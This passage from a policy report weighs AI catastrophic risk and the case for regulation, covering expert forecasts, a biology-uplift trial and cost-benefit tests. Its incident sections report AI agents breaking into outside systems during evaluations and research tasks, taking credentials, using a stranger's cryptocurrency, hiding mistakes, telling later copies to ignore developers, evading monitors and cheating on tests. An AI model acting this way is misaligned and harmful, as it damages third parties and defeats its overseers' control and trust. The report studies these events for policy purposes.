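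The 2026 superforecasters seem less sceptical than earlier ones. They were slightly more likely than experts to expect an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panels and questions differed, but the results suggest that many people who doubt AI will end humanity still expect serious accidents.

### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked on AI, and 111 answered. Two-thirds were academics, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that paid for the study. Field found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and tends to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent that develops drives of its own, such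 as self-preservation.

The groups disagree less than the public argument suggests. Seventy-seven percent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These views are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still be worth working on.

Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources help an AI system achieve almost any goal, so it might resist control without malice. Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated.

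But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. It may also be that worry leads people to read about safety, and not the reverse. Field gave his respondents short texts on the subject, and their views hardly changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the texts should have had more effect.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a much longer discussion would narrow the disagreement. It had 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI work together for about eight weeks. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants, all of them experts, lowered their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 from about 25 percent to 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, moved from about 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent,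 so most of the gap remained.

The worried group and the sceptics both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans is dangerous by default, because nobody knows how to give it the right goals and competition would push companies to use it anyway. The sceptics reasoned that species as widespread as ours are rarely wiped out, so they wanted strong evidence before predicting it. They also expected people to notice trouble and respond before it was too late.

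Part of the gap also depended on the deadline and on which outcomes counted. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a broader set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population and widespread misery, the sceptics' median rose to 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. Many of the sceptics thought AI could eventually cause serious harm but doubted that it would cause extinction this century.

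The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the exact figure deserves limited weight. Still, it suggests that a government waiting for the experts to agree will probably wait a very long time.

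### Danger within years

Some experts see a serious risk of disaster from AI, possibly soon. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

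Experts' worry about timing rests largely on AI that does AI research. If models can do the work of the people who build them, a company can run many thousands of copies at once, and each generation helps build the next one faster. Safety checks and new laws still take time, so models could outgrow the tests and safeguards built for weaker ones. If such a model also pursues goals its developers did not intend, it has a reason to hide this until nobody can stop it.

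A frontier model could also do great harm while obeying its user, so this danger doesn't depend on any theory about AI's goals. For example, releasing an engineered virus has required rare skills as well as the wish to kill, and few people have had both. If a model supplied the skills, a person would need only the wish to kill.

People inside the industry share some of these fears. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI development accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it. The signatories know the models better than almost anyone outside the companies. They also benefit financially if people believe their product is about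 to change the world, though asking for a way to slow it down would be an unusual way to promote it.

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Researchers can hold this policy view for many reasons. One who puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent might want to slow down, while one who puts it at 20 percent might think a slowdown would only give the lead to someone worse.

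Distinguished experts disagree enormously about the risk from AI, and averaging their personal estimates would hide that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures ranging from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at effectively zero, according to Field. The estimates are also hard to compare, because many of these people do not give a date, and some mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control.

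### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. Invention can be very fast, while adoption takes decades. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people, rules and caution slow adoption further. By this reasoning, even if a model passed every benchmark next year, most hospitals and law firms would still work much as before.

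Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system much power. A very clever AI would still need access to money, machines and networks, and people can limit that access with existing tools such as audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They would put many defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a polite email asking someone to open an attachment can't determine whether the sender is a colleague or a criminal, but the recipient's email filter is more likely to detect the difference.

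They therefore argue for resilience, making society better able to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. They favour more incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, but oppose licensing and other attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Such limits become hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so that one failure can hurt the whole economy. They warn that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures meant for superintelligence would themselves do harm.

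This is a serious argument against approval regulation, and it would hold even if AI keeps improving quickly. It is strongest for harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, and weaker for hacking or biological weapons, because an attacker using AI can disable the computers of a hospital that has never bought an AI product. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the hospital's defenders get better tools too. That is true, but an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to replace old software. A government could also combine resilience with some control over the release of the most capable models, by strengthening hospitals' defences and asking developers to delay release until it has done so.

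### Harms that already exist

Other experts think the argument about extinction draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now. In March 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument in response to the open letter that Kurzweil had declined to sign. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

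Some of Field's respondents agreed. One wrote that the most pressing risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another described slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, no risk came close to a majority. About 27 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24 percent the centralisation of power and 22 percent disinformation and influence.

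Losses from cybercrime are easier to measure than the risk of extinction. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, twice as much as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These totals include crimes that involve no AI, so the $24 billion difference between the two forecasts is a better guide to what AI adds.

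People who prioritize present harms usually want more regulation, and Gebru and her co-authors called for rules that require companies to be open about their data and systems. They disagree with people who fear extinction about what the rules should cover. If the main danger is discrimination or fraud, existing agencies already have much of the authority and knowledge they need, and a regulator that only tests frontier models for biological weapons risks would miss most of the problem. Doubts about extinction are therefore at least as often a reason to want a different regulator as to want none.

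Concern about the concentration of power doesn't belong clearly to either camp. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI makes surveillance and censorship easier. For anyone with this worry, a powerful AI agency could add to the danger if the wrong government controlled it.

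### What an international panel could agree on

The International AI Safety Report is AI's closest equivalent to the UN climate panel's reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 governments nominate advisers. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers Saeri and colleagues' full range of risks, from everyday failures to loss of control, but makes no policy recommendations.

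The contributors agreed that general-purpose AI had kept improving, particularly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, though it still failed at some tasks that seem easy. They also agreed that criminals were using it for fraud and that it was helping hackers. They were less sure about biological weapons, but several developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons.

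Experts disagreed most about loss of control, and the report describes their views of its likelihood as varying widely. Its contributors judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities loss of control would require, though the systems were improving at some of them. The contributors also left open whether progress up to 2030 would slow, continue or speed up, and the economists among them disagreed about how many jobs AI would replace.

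Experts broadly agree about harms for which there is already evidence, and disagree about those that depend on future models. This is reasonable, but it makes a report of their views more useful on fraud than on catastrophe. Such a report also dates quickly, and the second edition appeared before the escapes and attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which bear directly on its judgement about control.

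### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that what the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

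The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had also thought this unlikely, giving it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

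Other forecasts missed by less. Most LEAP forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80 percent of the time. It reached that level in April. They also expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July.

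Todd chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short time, so the pattern could change. But several groups underestimated AI progress across several subjects, as did the Olympiad forecasts of 2022. Experts' dates for powerful AI are therefore probably too late, and the 2023 survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 look especially doubtful.

The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than one might expect. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. People have adopted AI faster than forecasters expected, and it can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century, but most of the economy has changed little.

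Todd scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and use, none of which measures harm. Somebody who expected AI to solve hard mathematics this year might also have expected it to be safe. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far more reasonable than it did ten years ago, but he could still be wrong that people can manage the dangers.

There is an indirect connection, though, because many experts' estimates of harm depend on the speed of progress. If the LEAP experts raised the chance of rapid progress from 23 percent to a hypothetical 60 percent and changed nothing else, the rough calculation above would give a 6.8 percent chance by 2100 that AI kills a tenth of humanity, up from 3.8 percent. Their rapid-progress scenario also requires machines that match the best humans at physical tasks, so success in mathematics is only partial evidence for it. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster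 progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

Governments can also act sooner than forecasters expect. The LEAP experts gave a one in four chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and an even chance by 2030. Two days after the round closed on June 10, 2026, the Commerce Department issued its directive against Fable and Mythos. The institute did not count the directive because both models had already been released, but by the end of the month OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request.

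## What incidents, trials and tests have shown

In April 2023, Musk called AI a potential risk to the public. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of a technology company and a government agency, although nobody had told them to. The risk of such break-ins is no longer just potential, though nobody has reported any injuries and the known damage was small.

An incident proves that a certain kind of failure can happen, but it is poor evidence of how often, because the public hears only of cases that somebody noticed and made public. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of one had been 10 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared four years ago, there would have been about a 66 percent chance of reaching today without one.

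### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using 898 exercises in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. It gave the models weaker safeguards than its public products to see what they could do. The exercises included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck usually kept trying. They found ways onto the internet, used an internal server as a message board to share discoveries, and searched for answers in other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

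OpenAI thinks its training may have contributed to the break-in. During one training run, a model increasingly cheated by probing the systems around it, and the training rewarded this. The break-in did not improve the agents' results. Most of them already had the answer they needed but had misread how OpenAI scored the test.

In this account, some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This behavior doesn't require malice, and it is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. It should trouble people who see AI as an easily controlled tool. But the evidence is weaker because the agents were taking a hacking test, where passwords are an obvious target.

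The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had got into its systems too, and that OpenAI confirmed its models had broken into four accounts across four services. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

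OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a server outage in early July did not know how serious this was. They fixed the server and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19, and the company publicly admitted its role on July 21. People familiar with the investigation said the threat was long contained and the FBI had been alerted by the time OpenAI noticed, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

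### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Like the models in the Hugging Face attack, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to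 have been accessed "at this stage". Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not see the email for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI did take too long, waiting four weeks to write, but his own government was not especially quick either. The breach has strengthened his government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

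### Nineteen published cases

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The page listed 19 cases by October 16, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

OpenAI rated two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, an agent looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. A third agent questioned whether it was allowed to use a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, decided it could because it had found the details in public, and used the wallet to pay for something it needed. It later reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

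Many of the other cases are less dramatic. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models hid their mistakes, uploaded files to public websites without asking, or made up earnings figures they could not find. These cases differ from ordinary software faults because the models tried to conceal some of them. One model left instructions for its later self to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found such instructions in 27 summaries.

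OpenAI uses AI models to grade other models, and this check has failed too. In the hospital case, a grader marked some of the agent's work as correct even though the agent had bypassed the website's controls. In the most recent case, on October 6, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

The number of published cases is weak evidence of which company has the most dangerous models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects 24 incidents from public documents. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's reports on three of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may have misbehaved more often, but it is at least as likely that Anthropic published more about them.

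### A trial with 153 novices

A randomised trial can show how much AI helps someone who wants to do harm, but an incident cannot, because nobody knows what that person would have managed without AI. The main fear in biology is that AI could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 an OpenAI model had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. However, laboratory work also takes practical skill.

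Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of experience. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

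Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is this wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference, but this is not proof that AI did not help.

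Some of the other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly all the steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource.

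AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who knew how to use them might have gained more.

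Forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future repeat of the Hong trial found a fivefold improvement (Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The original trial makes an effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. The newest models it tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in its last weeks. Between that summer and September 2026, AI went from Olympiad gold in mathematics to solving a Millennium Prize problem. A model's skill at mathematics does not help its users keep cells alive, but the models in the trial also made frequent factual mistakes, which newer models may avoid. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

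The trial's results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. That is quick for science but slow compared with AI development, so a regulator that waited for such a trial before each decision would always be judging the previous generation of models.

### What tests before release can prove

Developers rely mostly on faster tests, which can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. When a model doesn't do it in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

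Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

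The first judgement is more credible than the second, because a company has little to gain from overstating the danger of a product it wants to sell. Even so, treating a model as having reached a threshold is a decision about precautions, and does not prove that a novice could use the model to build a weapon. The second judgement may well be right, but Anthropic both set the threshold and decided whether the model had reached it.

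Models can also make tests less reliable by cheating. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers have all disclosed that some models tried to cheat on tests of their hacking skills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). A model that cheats may score higher than its actual skills warrant.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI relied largely on such written reasoning to work out why its agents attacked Hugging Face. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or tailor it to whoever will read it, investigators may know what an agent did but not why.

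### Early warnings or small accidents

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Fried and Sabin report that Amodei and other prominent technologists fear it was only the beginning, while many security experts say basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them both explanations are partly right, because models had improved faster than the company expected and its security had not been good enough.

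The security experts have the better account of what has happened so far. None of the known incidents came close to California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The remedies were also fairly ordinary. OpenAI now blocks models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and monitors far more of their activity.

Basic controls would have worked, but this is not very reassuring, because one of the world's richest AI developers did not have them. Neglecting a cheap precaution while racing to build the next model is the kind of corner-cutting that Musk wanted a referee to stop. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

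Luck also helped keep the damage small. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Services Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI told it. The agents were looking for test answers and statistics. Someone with control of the same servers who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom could have done far more harm.

If the security experts are also right about the future, serious incidents should become rare as developers adopt better controls, even though the models keep improving. It is too early to tell. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from before it tightened its security, which is encouraging, but the company often took months to find them, so there may be cases from the autumn that nobody has found yet.

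### Who told the public

OpenAI was neither the first to notice every incident nor the first to make it public:

| | Began | Who noticed first | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German wiki** | Mid-May | The site's moderators, by June | Outside researchers and Reuters, in September |
| **Medicare portal** | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | The prime minister, after OpenAI's email |
| **Cryptocurrency payment** | June 26 | OpenAI, in September | OpenAI, in October |
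| **Hugging Face** | July 10 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 |

Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant programming wiki over about two months, trading tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI had known about the case for weeks when the story broke. It said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported signs of the agents on 12 more websites.

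Outsiders can sometimes discover that an agent has accessed a system it should not have, but they can rarely find out why, and they cannot see inside a developer's own network. The public knows about the 956 stolen secrets, the warning signs in May and the training that rewarded cheating only because OpenAI chose to publish them. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach. OpenAI deserves some credit for this openness, although Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still left things out.

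On September 16, OpenAI adopted its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company promises to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, Fried and Sabin write. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer, although people outside the company most need to know about these. Employees who think OpenAI is wrongly withholding a case can appeal to its senior leaders, so the final decision stays with the company.

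Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that searches billions of old records and publishes what it finds will seem more reckless than a competitor that never searches. A legal duty to report would reduce this disadvantage if someone could check whether companies comply. Even then, a duty to inform California, like the one in SB 53, does not guarantee that anyone will tell a hacked agency in Australia.

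A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, if it had covered the case, would have brought the notification forward by at least 26 days. But OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find the breach, and a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents to shorten that delay.

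## When a disputed risk justifies rules in advance

The incidents of 2026 did little damage, and experts disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about the chance of something far worse. A government can act without settling that disagreement. Homeowners who don't expect a fire still buy fire insurance if they think the cover is worth the premium. With AI, the government has no quoted premium, so it has to estimate both the danger and the cost of protection.

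### Putting numbers into the test

Under the earlier test, a dedicated regulator is worth having if *p* × *h* × *r* > *c*. Here *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *h* is the harm it would cause, *r* is the share of that harm that only the regulator would remove, and *c* is the regulator's full yearly cost.

American presidents of both parties have told agencies to weigh benefits against costs in this way, starting with an order in 1981, according to the National AI Advisory Committee's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*. Congress, which would have to create an AI regulator, is not required to do this, but the comparison is still useful.

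In an invented example, an AI disaster that would kill a million Americans has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, and a regulator would reduce that risk by 10 percent. At $13 million per life, the disaster would do $13 trillion of harm, so the expected loss is $13 billion a year. The regulator would prevent $1.3 billion of that loss each year.

That easily covers a budget of $100 million. But suppose the regulator also delayed new medicines and other benefits worth $5 billion a year. Its full cost would then be $5.1 billion, and it would have to remove about 39 percent of the risk to break even. A regulator that only gathered information and delayed nothing would break even at 0.8 percent. The result depends almost entirely on how much the regulator delays useful products.

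The value of *r* also depends on which danger a rule is meant to reduce, so "AI risk" as a whole has no single *r*. According to the committee's guide, a tax on computing might reduce pollution from data centres but could make it harder to find errors in AI systems, because that also takes computing power.

### The range of expert estimates

Most expert forecasts concern disasters that would kill far more than a million people. The table below applies the same $5.1 billion cost to three of the earlier forecasts. It spreads each risk evenly over the years to 2100 and counts only American lives, at $13 million each. It assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a smaller disaster would kill the same share of Americans as of other people.

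| Forecast for 2100 | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year | Share the regulator must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sceptics in the 2023 discussion project:** 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe | 0.0016% | $69 billion | 7.4% |
| **LEAP experts, scenarios combined:** 3.8% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 0.05% | $227 billion | 2.2% |
| **Worried experts in the 2023 project:** 20% chance of existential catastrophe | 0.26% | $11.5 trillion | 0.04% |

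Even on the sceptics' estimate, a regulator that removed 7.4 percent of the risk would justify its cost. The probability matters more for the smaller disaster, a million deaths. If the yearly chance of that disaster were below about 0.04 percent, even a regulator that removed the whole risk would not justify a cost of $5.1 billion.

The sceptics could reasonably reject a regulator. They expected people to notice trouble and respond in time, so they would probably think a new agency adds very little. Nobody has measured whether a regulator would remove 7 percent of the risk of extinction or none of it.

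Regulation might even increase the risk. Suppose American rules let a more careless foreign developer take the lead, and this raised the risk by a thousandth of its current size. On the worried experts' numbers, the extra expected loss would be $11.5 billion a year. High stakes make choosing the right policy more important, but they are not in themselves a reason to regulate.

Estimates of the value of a life are also unreliable at this scale, because economists infer them from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. An expected loss of $11.5 trillion a year is more than a third of US annual output, and nobody has observed a country deciding whether to pay that much.

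### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the value of lowering the risk of extinction. He started from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person.

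In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety during a dangerous period of about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. With no spending on safety, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can at most halve this risk, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

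The model also gives a condition for spending anything at all, which is approximately

*e* × *T* × *W* > 1.

Here *e* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, and *T* is the length of the dangerous period in years. *W* is the expected value, in years of output, of the lives that removing all of the removable risk would save. With Jones's main assumptions, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side would fall to 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the money were only a fifth as effective.

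Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. These simulations gave no weight to future generations. Giving them a modest weight raised the average to 18.4 percent.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, about 20,000 times CAISI's budget. Companies' own safety work counts towards the total, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall. But even if Jones's figure were a hundred times too high, the correct amount would still be about 200 times CAISI's budget.

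The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how well the spending would work. Jones let this vary from no effect to almost complete success because there is hardly any evidence to narrow the range. A government also has to choose one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to reality, and the average of the budgets that are best in each simulation is not necessarily the best choice.

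Jones assumes that AI will arrive no matter how much people spend on safety, so his estimate leaves out the harm from delaying AI's benefits, which could be large. In an earlier paper, he found that if AI lowers mortality, fairly large risks can be worth taking to develop it. His estimate is therefore a better argument for safety research, which he suggests funding with a tax on AI chips, than for a regulator that holds products back.

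### Probabilities nobody can state

The test needs a value for *p*, and some people think nobody can honestly estimate one for an event such as losing control of AI. One response is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires the makers of a new technology to show it is safe before anyone may use it.

Cass Sunstein, who now wants an AI commission, is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that, taken strictly, it forbids every course of action, because precautions create risks too. Applied to AI, it would forbid both releasing a model that might help a terrorist and holding it back, since the model might have found a medicine that saves lives. The principle seems to give clear advice only when people consider just one of the two risks.

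Sunstein kept a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can put a probability on it, a government may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He added that the government should still consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm, because this keeps choices open until people know more.

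Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so anyone who followed it in daily life would never cross a road. It is most reasonable when a precaution sacrifices little. Two months of tests before a release would sacrifice less than a permanent ban, whose own worst outcome includes all the deaths that AI medicine might have prevented.

Some evidence is also needed to distinguish a serious worst case from a frightening story. In the Hugging Face attack, agents collected passwords that they did not need for their own exercises, which makes one route to a loss of control less speculative than it was in 2023. Sunstein did not discuss any of this in his 2026 post on the commission. He cited public concern, but his earlier books offer a better argument for the commission.

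### Waiting to learn

Opponents of early rules often say the government should wait until it knows more. They can be right even when a rule passes the expected-loss test.

Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a danger is real, in which case a rule would prevent $8 billion of expected harm a year. Otherwise it would prevent nothing. The rule costs $5 billion a year, so on average it gains $0.6 billion. Suppose also that after one year everybody will know whether the danger is real. Over ten years, the choices compare like this:

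| Policy | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| **Adopt a rule that nobody can repeal** | $6 billion |
| **Wait a year, then adopt the rule if the danger is real** | $18.9 billion |
| **Adopt the rule now and repeal it after a year if the danger is not real** | $19.5 billion |
| **Wait a year and find that it is too late for a rule** | $0 |

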